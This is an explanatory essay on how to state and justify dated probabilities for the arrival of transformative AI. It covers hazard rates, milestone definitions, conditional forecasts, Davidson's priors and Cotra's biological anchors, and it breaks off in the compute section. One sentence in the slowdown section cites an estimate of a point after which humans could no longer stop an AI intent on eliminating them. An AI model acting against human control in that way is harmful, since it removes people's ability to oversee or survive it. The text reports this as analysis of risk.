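# Probability forecasts for the arrival date of transformative AI, and how to justify them

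## What a dated probability for AI says

People who forecast the future of artificial intelligence often give the probability that something will happen by a certain date, such as an 85 percent chance that transformative AI will arrive before 2040. Transformative AI means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people can. These forecasts matter for decisions about regulation, research funding and careers. They differ widely, with some forecasters expecting the main milestones in 2027 and others after 2050.

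A forecaster reaches a number like 85 percent by judgment rather than measurement. The forecaster usually starts from how often comparable things have happened, adjusts for trends in computing power and AI capabilities, allows for delays, and gives some weight to what other people expect. The result is a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim given what that person knows. Two people who know different things can hold different credences about the same event without either making a mistake. Readers can compare their numbers only if both say how the probability spreads over the years, what would count as arrival, and under what conditions the forecast applies.

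### How 85 percent spreads over thirteen years

A forecaster who says at the end of 2026 that AGI has an 85 percent chance of arriving before 2040 is giving odds of 17 to 3. If she means it, she should think it fair to stake $17 on arrival against somebody else's $3. Odds are a useful check near the top of the scale, where a small change in percentage can be a large change in odds. Going from 85 to 95 percent raises the odds from just under 6 to 1 to 19 to 1, and she would need much better evidence to justify it.

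Her 85 percent is a cumulative probability, the chance that the event has happened by a given date. Tom Davidson, in a report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, writes this as pr(AGI by year X), where X can be any year. A complete forecast is a curve that gives a probability for every X. The figure for 2040 is one point on that curve, and many different curves pass through the same point.

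The simplest of these curves has a constant yearly hazard, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. AGI misses the deadline only if it does not arrive in any of the 13 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2039. With a hazard of h, the chance of that is (1 − h)^13. Setting this equal to 0.15 gives h = 1 − 0.15^(1/13), or about 13.6 percent a year. Dividing 85 by 13 gives 6.5 percent, which is too low because the hazard applies only to the cases in which AGI has not yet arrived, and there are fewer of those every year.

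Another forecaster might think that the next few years are unusually promising and that, if they pass without AGI, something must have gone wrong. Suppose she puts the hazard at 25 percent a year through 2030 and at about 8 percent a year after that. The chance of no arrival before 2040 is 0.75^4 × 0.92^9, which again comes to about 0.15, although her forecast differs from the earlier one in almost every other respect.

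| | Constant hazard | Front-loaded hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival in 2027 | 13.6% | 25% |
| Chance of arrival by the end of 2030 | 44% | 68% |
| Median date | autumn 2031 | mid-2029 |
| Chance of arrival before 2040 | 85% | 85% |
| Chance of arrival before 2040, if nothing has come by the end of 2030 | 73% | 53% |

The median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50 percent likely. The two medians differ by more than two years, but the bottom row matters more. With nine years remaining at the end of 2030, the chance of arrival is 73 percent at 13.6 percent a year, but only 53 percent at 8 percent a year. So two people who agree today could be far apart in January 2031, even though they watched the same four years go by.

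Both forecasters also have to lower their 85 percent as years pass without transformative AI. The forecaster with the constant hazard can keep saying "85 percent within thirteen years", but by January 2031 those thirteen years run to the end of 2043. If she still gives 85 percent for arrival before 2040 at that point, she should be able to name something she has learned that offsets the four years in which it didn't arrive.

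One reason a forecaster's hazard might fall over time is that she is unsure whether current methods are enough to reach AGI. Suppose she gives a 70 percent probability to current methods leading to AGI fairly directly, with a hazard of 30 percent a year, and 30 percent to something important being missing, with a hazard of 5.5 percent a year. Together these also give an 85 percent chance of AGI before 2040. Her overall hazard for 2027 is about 23 percent. Each year without AGI is evidence that something is missing, so her hazard falls to 16 percent by 2031 and 7 percent by 2039, although neither underlying rate has changed. The effect is milder in Davidson's framework, where each further year of failure slightly lowers the estimated chance of success in the next.

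A forecast's late tail is the probability it gives to dates long after the median, or to the event never happening. A forecast of "85 percent before 2040" leaves 15 percent for later dates or never, but gives no information about how that 15 percent is spread. If the constant hazard continued, less than 4 percent would be left for 2050 and beyond. Working forecasters tend to leave more than that. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model that a small research group published with its members' personal estimates, contains two examples. Eli Lifland's distribution for the full automation of coding had its median in mid-2032, with the 10th percentile five years earlier, in mid-2027, and the 90th percentile more than 50 years later, in 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median for the same event was late 2029, still gave a 6 percent chance that there would be no AGI even in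 2050.

People often misunderstand lopsided curves like these. On the constant-hazard curve, the most likely single year is always the next one. The probability is 13.6 percent for 2027, 11.7 percent for 2028, and lower for each later year, even though the median is in 2031. A forecaster can therefore name 2027 as the most probable year and still think that AGI will probably come later. This misunderstanding arose over *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Seven months after publication, they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

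### What has to arrive

This arithmetic works for any event, but the choice of event can change the probability more than the arithmetic does. AI Futures Project largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones in its own modelling because people define AGI in so many ways.

The nearest of them is the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes it as an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would give up its human programmers rather than the AI. A company could make that choice and still get plenty of value from having both, so the arrival of an Automated Coder does not mean that programmers have nothing left to contribute. The test also covers only programming at the leading AI company.

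An AI counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher if a company would rather rely on it alone for research than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This test is harder than the corresponding one for coding because research also requires choosing directions, picking experiments and drawing the right lessons from them, skills that the group collectively calls research taste.

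Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work, and so could do the whole range of white-collar jobs. Ryan Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* uses a stricter definition, in which the AI must also be at least twice as fast as the experts and cost no more than five times as much. Davidson counts a program as AGI only if it can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. A system that matched people at everything but cost ten times as much to run would fail both Davidson's test and Greenblatt's, though it would satisfy many looser definitions of AGI.

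Forecasts vary with the milestone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) judged that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, and gave between 35 and 65 percent for TED-AI before 2028. They expect these milestones to be close together because an AI that can do AI research can help build its successor. Other milestones are much further apart. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median answer was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. An 85 percent chance before 2040 would therefore be a cautious forecast for an Automated Coder, compared with the November forecasts, but a bold one for the automation of all human occupations.

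Transformative AI, unlike the other milestones, is defined by its effect on society, and a capability can exist for years before it has much effect. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that AI able to do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs could not necessarily do all of them at once, because there might not be enough computing power to run that many copies, and regulation might keep it out of some jobs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things people mean by AI timelines, including the development of a system with particular capabilities, an impact on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the course of events. Someone who gives 85 percent for the first of these might reasonably give much less for the others.

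### Alexander's forecast of June 2026

For example, the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, defined AGI in *My AI Opinions* (2026) as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045.

If each of those dates means the end of the year, the hazard is about 17 percent a year from June 2026 to the end of 2027. It then drops to about 6 percent a year and stays near there until 2045. A quarter of the probability lies after 2045.

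Alexander bases the early part of his curve on the view that AI is in one sense already smart enough, since it can answer questions in quantum physics that require more raw intelligence than most office work. He thinks it is held back because it gets confused, makes things up, lacks awareness of its situation and is poor at acting independently. But the length of task that AI can complete, which the evaluation group METR tracks, has been growing exponentially. If the trend continues, AI will cross the human level near the early end of his range. Progress could be faster still if AI speeds up AI research. Alexander calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his model, because nobody knows what happens when research talent becomes abundant and computing power does not. The lack of computing power might stall the speed-up, or progress might become extremely fast.

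For the middle and later dates, he offers several ways progress could stall. Improvement might get harder towards the top of the human range, where there is less to train on. AI might need a kind of continuous learning that written notes to itself cannot replace. A worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 might slow progress more than he expects. For dates past 2045, his main reason is that he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything", and some smart people think that very late arrival is possible. This allows for model uncertainty, the chance that the method behind a forecast is wrong.

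He gives no figure for the end of 2039, so we have to calculate one to compare his forecast with the running example. With a hazard of 6 percent a year, his cumulative probability rises from 50 percent at the end of 2034 to roughly 64 percent at the end of 2039. The odds are then a little under 2 to 1, compared with almost 6 to 1 in the running example. This is a real disagreement, though both forecasters think arrival before 2040 is more likely than not.

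The estimate so far covers only what AI could do. Alexander separately estimates a diffusion gap, the time from when AI could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to when it does half of them. He gives a 25 percent chance that the gap is under 3 years and a 50 percent chance that it is under 10. A rough way to combine the two estimates is to split the possible arrival dates into periods, count the years from each period to 2040, and use his two figures to estimate how likely the gap is to be shorter than that.

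| AGI arrives | Probability | Years left before 2040 | Chance that the gap fits | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 25% | 12 or more | 50% | 12.5% |
| 2028 to 2034 | 25% | 5 to 12 | 40% | 10% |
| 2035 to 2039 | 14% | under 5 | 20% | 3% |
| Any time before 2040 | 64% | | | about 25% |

The chance falls from 64 percent to about 25 percent. The percentages in the fourth column are rough. The 50 percent in the top row is a minimum, because twelve years is longer than ten. The calculation also assumes that the gap is no shorter for late arrivals than for early ones. Reasonable changes to these steps move the total by only a few points. A reader who took Alexander's AGI forecast for a forecast of mass automation would overestimate the chance by a factor of more than two.

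It is debatable whether the gap should be this long. Alexander starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being present in most jobs. He shortens that estimate because AI has so far spread faster than the PC in nearly every way. Companies that wanted computers had to hire technicians and buy specialist software, but AGI could do that work itself, so its adoption might be very quick. Regulation could slow adoption, and he attributes to it almost all of the chance that the gap exceeds ten years. He is still fairly optimistic about regulation, because the self-driving car company Waymo has faced a regulatory delay of only about five years.

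AI could also transform society without offices reorganising first. Alexander estimates the time from AGI to an AI that could, given laboratories and factories, produce a century's worth of technological progress in one year. He gives a 25 percent chance that this takes less than 2 years, 50 percent that it takes less than 10, and 75 percent that it takes less than 50. Using the same coarse steps, the chance of such an AI before 2040 is also about 25 percent. The two chances can't simply be added, because both outcomes depend on AGI arriving early and so overlap heavily. Still, on his numbers, the chance of transformative AI before 2040 is probably somewhat higher than the table's total.

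The scenario Alexander considers most likely has AGI arriving in 2031 and AI doing more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s. There is no contradiction, because a scenario can be more likely than any other single scenario and still be less likely than all the others combined, just as 2027 can be the most probable year on a curve whose median is in 2031.

Alexander's June dates also come from before a shift in the forecasts he relied on. He wrote that he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project, siding with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones. Five months later, the project's forecasters all moved towards 2027, chiefly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. The June figures are still a good illustration of how to lay out a forecast.

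### "Assuming no deliberate slowdown"

Lifland and colleagues wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Alexander's dates all assume no nuclear war or similar catastrophe and no international pause on AI research. These conditions change the event being forecast. A conditional forecast gives the probability of arrival only in futures where the condition holds, while an unconditional forecast covers all futures, including those where governments or companies intervene.

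Getting from one to the other takes two more numbers:

P(arrival) = P(arrival if no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(arrival if slowdown) × P(slowdown)

Suppose the 85 percent in the running example assumes no slowdown. The forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a serious slowdown, in which case she gives AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving before 2040. Her unconditional figure is 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 73 percent. She could honestly publish either the 85 or the 73 percent. If the slowdown she has in mind is long, the 25 percent falls towards zero and the total towards 68 percent. Alexander thinks a well-designed pause could delay AGI by 20 to 50 years.

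Alexander puts the chance at about 40 percent that the United States and China will agree on a pause before AI passes a point of no return, after which humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He expects that point to come a median of ten years after AGI, so some of the pauses he counts would begin too late to delay AGI. The probability that belongs in the formula is therefore lower than 40 percent, but he does not say how much lower.

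A subtler problem is that a forecast assuming no slowdown can be read in two ways, which give different probabilities. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains the difference with elections. Asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win is different from asking whether a Democratic victory would harm the economy, because a bad economy may be the reason they win. Similarly, a pause takes time to negotiate, and if AGI arrives in 2027 there will hardly have been any time. Futures in which AI came quickly are therefore overrepresented among those without a pause. Looking only at futures without a pause gives a higher probability of early arrival than asking what would happen if everyone agreed today to leave AI research alone. Forecasters who write "assuming no slowdown" usually seem to mean the second, though the words fit the first at least as well.

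Conditions also make a forecast harder to check. When the condition of a conditional bet fails, a prediction market refunds everyone. Similarly, if a treaty halts AI development in 2028, nobody will find out whether 85 percent was a good estimate of the chance of arrival before 2040 without a slowdown. A vague condition makes this worse, since the forecaster can decide afterwards whether a delay was "substantial". It helps to say in advance roughly how long a delay would have to be to count, and who would have to impose it.

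### What it means for the number to be right

Even when the event and the conditions are specified, whether AGI arrives before 2040 won't prove an 85 percent forecast right or wrong. People can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how well her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about 85 in 100 of the claims to which she gives 85 percent come true. Calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts, and it isn't enough to make a forecaster useful. Someone who gave every claim the same average probability could be perfectly calibrated and tell you almost nothing.

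AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so a forecaster's track record has to come from other questions, and it may not carry over to this one. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters, who do well in most fields, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One miss means little, because events with a 5 percent chance should happen one time in twenty, but a run of misses in the same direction is more worrying. It suggests that a good general record is weak support for anybody's 85 percent forecast, and equally weak support for a much lower one.

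## The starting estimate before looking at AI progress

A forecaster who gives AGI before 2040 an 85 percent probability first needs an estimate that ignores AI progress, to see how strong the evidence from that progress has to be. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) works out what probability a hypothetical person should give to AGI by a particular year if they have been isolated since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. Once a year, this person learns how much effort has gone into AI research and whether anyone has built AGI, but hears nothing about what AI programs can do.

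### Laplace's rule of succession

The calculation starts from a problem that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace posed. If you know only that the sun has risen on each of the N days so far, how likely is it to rise tomorrow? Three sunrises in a row wouldn't justify certainty about a fourth, even though the sun rose on 100 percent of those days. Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that before any observations, every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises, the probability of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

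For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and all 70 trials since 1956 have been failures. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives 1 success in 72 trials, so the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/72, or 1.4 percent. The chance over the 13 years from 2027 to 2039 is about 15 percent.

Davidson thinks Laplace's rule is much too optimistic about AGI. Before any failures are observed, the rule uses only the two imaginary trials, so it gives a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 percent within ten years. Very few ambitious research projects succeed that quickly. The ten-year figure also rises to 99 percent if each trial lasts a month instead of a year, even though the choice of trial length has no bearing on how hard AGI is to build.

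### A lower first guess

Davidson lets the forecaster choose the numbers that Laplace's rule fixes. The most important is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of trying. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2, but Davidson prefers a value between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. The forecaster also chooses a start date and decides what counts as a trial.

The last choice is the number of virtual successes, the imaginary successes counted before research begins. It controls how fast the estimate falls with each failure. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years pass without AGI. With one virtual success, the chance for the following year falls to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success it falls to 1/600, and with ten it falls only to 1/105. Davidson finds the fall to 1/150 the most reasonable of the three and prefers values between a half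 and one.

With one virtual success the arithmetic is short. Call the first-trial probability p. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(1/p + n), so the chance of another failure is

(1/p + n − 1)/(1/p + n)

To get the chance of failing m years in a row, multiply m of these fractions together, raising n by one each time. The top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the one before, which leaves (1/p + n − 1)/(1/p + n + m − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

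m/(1/p + n + m − 1)

For 2027 to 2039, m is 13 and n is 70. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 13/(300 + 70 + 12), or 3.4 percent. Davidson published results for arrival by the end of 2036, calculated from the end of 2020, so n was 64 and m was 16. The formula reproduces those results, as the second column of the table shows.

| First-trial probability | By 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | 2027 to 2039, seen from the end of 2026 | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 85% |
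|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | about 470 |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.4% | about 160 |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 7.1% | about 74 |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 15% | about 31 |

These figures give little support to the argument, sometimes made, that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for decades without success. Someone in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/300 would have estimated a 4.2 percent chance of AGI in the first 13 years of research. After 70 years of failure, the estimate for the next 13 years is 3.4 percent, less than one percentage point lower. The estimate is low mainly because the first-trial probability is low. A value of 1/300 means expecting, in 1956, that AGI would take about 300 years to become as likely as not.

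Counting failed years from a much earlier start date lowers the estimate only modestly if each year is weighted by the technological progress made in it. People have arguably been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, but technology advanced so slowly for most of that time that those years shouldn't count in full. With Davidson's weighting, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 amount to only 139 modern ones, and including them lowers the central estimate for 2036 from 4.2 to 3.1 percent.

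### Choosing a reference class

Davidson bases the first-trial probability on reference classes, groups of past cases similar enough to AGI to serve as a guide. He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that an established scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, with a median time of 75 years. Because this list leaves out the projects that failed, he cautiously estimates that such a field has a 25 percent chance of success in its first century, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. A more optimistic estimate, 50 percent in the first 50 years, gives 1/50.

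Two other classes set upper limits. If AGI would transform work and society, it shouldn't be more likely in a given year than transformations of that kind in general. Davidson assumes there have been two in history and that they become more likely when technology advances faster, which gives a limit of 1/130. The other limit comes from applying the same method to other technologies. He supposes that scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies. If he expects fewer than one of them to arrive every twenty years, the first-trial probability for each has to be below about 1/100.

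The best data come from mathematics, where a notable unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year. But Davidson considers this reference class the least informative, since proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI.

He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks people could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. A factor of three is enough to raise the estimate from 3.4 to 7.1 percent for the period 2027 to 2039. The starting estimate is therefore a judgment, and its decimal place comes from the arithmetic rather than from precise knowledge of the probability.

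### How much evidence it takes to reach 85 percent

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Updating on evidence means multiplying the odds by this ratio. The odds of arrival are about 0.035 to 1 at 3.4 percent and 5.67 to 1 at 85 percent, so moving from the first estimate to the second requires a likelihood ratio of about 160. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the other starting estimates.

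The forecaster might expect to see evidence of this strength in 80 percent of the futures in which AGI arrives before 2040, but in only 0.5 percent of those in which it doesn't. The second number is harder to justify, because she has to believe that the world would almost never look the way it does now if AGI were not coming by 2040.

In Alexander's example, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 after leading forecasters had thought it unlikely. A surprising event like this is strong evidence that AGI will arrive soon only if it is much more likely in futures where AGI does arrive soon than in futures where it doesn't. People also dispute whether such results show general ability. Suppose a forecaster would have expected AI to solve one of these problems by now in 30 percent of the futures with AGI before 2040 and in 3 percent of the others. The likelihood ratio is 10, which raises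 her estimate from 3.4 to 26 percent. A second piece of evidence, equally strong and independent of the first, would raise it to 78 percent, still short of 85.

A second, independent piece of evidence is hard to find. Most impressive AI results have common causes, such as larger training runs or better training methods. A forecaster who treats each result as separate evidence will count those causes many times.

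For example, suppose AI test results are evidence about AGI only because they help show whether current methods will keep producing broad improvements. She thinks they will in 90 percent of the futures with AGI before 2040 and in 30 percent of the others. Even if she were certain they will, the likelihood ratio would be only 90/30, or 3. Now suppose each test has an 80 percent chance of going well if current methods keep working and a 20 percent chance if they don't. One good result has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. If she sees eight good results and multiplies their ratios as if they were independent, she gets about 200, and her estimate jumps from 3.4 to 88 percent. The correct combined ratio is just under 3, which raises her estimate to less than 10 percent.

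To avoid this mistake, she should ask how probable each new result was given the results she had already seen. In the example, the second good result multiplies the odds by only 1.35, and the third by 1.1. To raise the odds much further, she needs evidence about something other than whether current methods keep working.

A ratio of 160 is still possible. Davidson points out that nobody should use a method like his to predict the release of the next iPhone once the company has announced the date. A reliable company so rarely announces a wrong date that the announcement outweighs any starting estimate. He makes a similar point about quantities that have grown steadily, such as the number of transistors on a chip. If we can measure how far AI is from AGI and how fast the gap is closing, those measurements should count for far more than the base rate. Much of the disagreement about timelines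 is over whether anyone can measure this.

### Counting researchers or computing power

So far each calendar year has counted as one trial, however much research took place in it. Davidson also tries counting a trial each time the total AI research ever done grows by 1 percent. He uses percentages because he is unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort needed, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years should count as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

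The number of researchers across all fields in the United States grew by about 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2014. AI research has grown faster, at around 11 percent a year, judging by the number of papers. On this measure, each calendar year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. This adds past failures as well as future chances, so the estimate less than doubles. For a first-trial probability of 1/300, the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2 to about 8 percent. If the growth continues, the same method gives about 6.4 percent for 2027 to 2039, and the likelihood ratio needed to reach 85 percent falls from 160 to about 83.

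Davidson's third version counts a trial whenever the computing power used for the largest AI training run grows by 1 percent. Because it has been growing very quickly, this version gives the highest central estimate, 15 percent by 2036. Part of the increase comes from a later start date, since Davidson gives half the weight to the view that AGI wasn't possible until developers could use at least as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks. On that view, most of the failures since 1956 are almost no evidence about the chance of success after that point.

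He then combines the three versions, giving each an initial weight of 30 percent and leaving 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. Versions in which AGI would probably have arrived by now lose weight because it hasn't. The result is an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent depending on the inputs. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, puts the combined forecast at about 11 percent by 2050 in its guide to the report, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022).

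These figures date from the end of 2020 and should fall slightly with each year that passes without AGI. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would be 4.6 percent. Raising that to 85 percent would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 120.

A forecaster can start from the higher figures, but they already reflect the growth in researchers or computing power, so she can't count that growth again as evidence that AGI is near.

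### Objections to the method

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, questioned its assumption that AI research works like a series of trials with the same chance of success each time, because research builds up in stages and nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic but argues that it makes little difference by now. He tested a model in which AGI needs several separate breakthroughs, keeping the chance of success within the first century at 25 percent. The model gives lower probabilities in the early decades and higher ones later. With two breakthroughs, the estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2 to 5.4 percent, and with a hundred it rises to 6.9 percent.

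This reply works only if the forecaster has no idea how many breakthroughs are still missing. Suppose she thinks researchers have been working on three unrelated problems since 1956 and have solved none. Then even Laplace's rule, which gives a 20 percent chance of solving a single problem by 2036, gives only a 0.8 percent chance of solving all three. She would need a good reason to think the problems are unrelated, since one new method might solve several at once.

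The external reviewers also objected to summing up so much uncertainty in a single number. You would give 50 percent to both a coin you know is fair and a coin you know nothing about, but you might not want to bet on them in the same way. The model also leaves out events such as a government banning AI research or a country attacking a rival that is close to AGI. Davidson accepted that a single figure suits people who choose the action with the best average outcome, and that more cautious decision-makers might want to keep the separate estimates. He also agreed that his result was one perspective on the question rather than a complete analysis.

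The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised another objection in the comments on an online summary, Davidson (2021), *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*. He was inclined to keep Laplace's rule because the Dartmouth researchers were very optimistic, and expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer. He also suspected double counting. We know that AGI is a highly ambitious goal partly because nobody has reached it, so a forecaster who lowers the first-trial probability because the goal is ambitious, and then lowers the estimate again for the years of failure, may be using the same fact twice.

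Davidson replied that AGI would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, because it would automate nearly all work. But he conceded that hindsight might have influenced his range of 1/1000 to 1/100, in which case the range is too low. He also argued against Laplace's rule. Suppose you start with a 20 percent chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise follow Laplace. The rule makes early AGI so likely that its failure to appear is strong evidence against the rule, and by 2020 you should be more than 90 percent sure that AGI is impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead, the chance that AGI is impossible rises only to 29 percent, so the lower first-trial probability gives AGI a better chance of arriving by 2036.

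The method's estimates barely change when the definition of AGI changes slightly, which is a limitation when comparing forecasts. The reference classes are too vague to separate an AI that can do 90 percent of office jobs from one that can do 99 percent, though people who study AI closely might expect the second to arrive years after the first.

### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

The likelihood ratio gives a precise meaning to the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which published Davidson's report. That year, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, he tried to work out how extraordinary the claim is. He suggests that when people find a claim too wild to believe, they usually have in mind some simple way of looking at it that makes it very unlikely. A founder may have excellent arguments that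 her startup will be the next Google, but almost no startups become Google, so she has to show what makes hers different.

For transformative AI, one such argument is that it would make this the most important century in history, which looks very unlikely given that there have been at least 500 centuries of human life and there may be millions more. Karnofsky answers that this century is already unusual. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and computers are less than a hundred years old. Allowing for some of this, he gets a starting probability of around 1 in 1,000. He admits this is still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate, and he relies on further evidence to close the gap.

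Another argument is that the world economy has grown by only a few percent a year for two centuries, and transformative AI would be a sudden break from that trend. Karnofsky replies that over thousands of years growth has mostly accelerated, and that one model of this longer history projects explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He still finds the economic argument reasonable, and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036.

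He is less persuaded by the complaint that experts have always said AGI was close. Experts were most overconfident from 1956 to about 1973. After that, few of them discussed human-level AI as coming soon, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

Karnofsky concludes that the burden of proof is not enormous. He gave transformative AI more than a 10 percent chance by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Davidson's report gives AGI 8, 13 and 20 percent by the same dates. Going from 13 to 50 percent requires a likelihood ratio of about 7, and going from 20 percent to two thirds requires 8, which one or two good pieces of evidence could supply.

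But this conclusion doesn't apply to a forecast of 85 percent before 2040. If we start from Davidson's central first-trial probability, that forecast needs evidence about twenty times as strong as Karnofsky's forecasts did. Someone can agree with everything Karnofsky says about the burden of proof and still think 85 percent requires much stronger evidence than he offered.

Karnofsky also warns against rejecting a claim just because it sounds wild or because its proponents say their cause is hugely important. Anyone who reasoned that way while living in the most important century would conclude that they weren't. This is a good reason to let evidence overturn a low starting estimate, but it doesn't reduce the amount of evidence needed.

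## Forecasts from the computing power required

A forecaster who wants evidence beyond the base rate can estimate how much computing power training transformative AI would take, and then when a developer will be able to afford it. The best-known forecast of this kind is the biological anchors model, released in 2020 by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She estimated the requirement by comparing AI training with the human brain and its evolution. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". The model's median date was about 2050, which now looks much too late, and most of the error came from one input.

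### How much computation training would take

Researchers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. Cotra asked how many FLOP it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train a single model that would be transformative if many copies of it were running. Nobody had built such a model, so she treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and looked for ways to count the computation that produced it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) lists her six answers and the weight she gave each.

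| Anchor | What training would have to match | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learning from tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with the brain's processing power and as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
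| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network learning from tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network learning from tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

Cotra gives most of the weight to the three horizon anchors. Each multiplies the brain's processing speed by the amount of experience a network of that size would need. That amount depends on how long it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped. This is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but it might take months for a model learning to run a research project, so each lesson requires far more computation. Cotra considered this waiting time, which she called the effective horizon length, her largest source of uncertainty.

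For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm. The resulting estimate is ten trillion times the lifetime anchor. Because the range is so wide, the forecast depends heavily on the weight given to each anchor, and Cotra chose these weights by judgment.

### When a developer could afford it

The other half of the model projects effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted upward for better algorithms. If a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations and algorithms a thousand times as efficient as those of 2020, the effective compute is 10^29 in 2020 terms. For the largest training run in year T,

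effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency relative to 2020

Cotra assumed that a developer would spend $1 billion on the largest run in 2025 and that this would double every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. She had a dollar buying 10^17 operations in 2020, with the price halving every two and a half years. For most anchors, algorithms halved the requirement every two to three years. By 2040 spending would reach about $180 billion, and a dollar would buy 256 times as much as in 2020. Taking two and a half years for algorithms as well gives another factor of 256, and multiplying everything together gives about 10^33 FLOP. (She also limited how far prices could fall and algorithms could improve, which makes little difference here.)

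The probability that someone can afford to train transformative AI by year T is then a sum over the possible requirements c:

P(affordable by T) = Σ P(requirement is c) × P(effective compute in T is at least c)

In a small example, a forecaster considers three possible computing requirements and assigns a 10 percent chance that none of them is enough. The forecaster's best guess for 2040 is 10^33 in the first case and 10^35 in the second.

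| Requirement | Probability | Chance it is affordable by 2040, best guess 10^33 | Chance it is affordable by 2040, best guess 10^35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 10^33 | 40% | 50% | 90% |
| 10^37 | 30% | 0% | 10% |
| Weighted total | | 40% | 59% |

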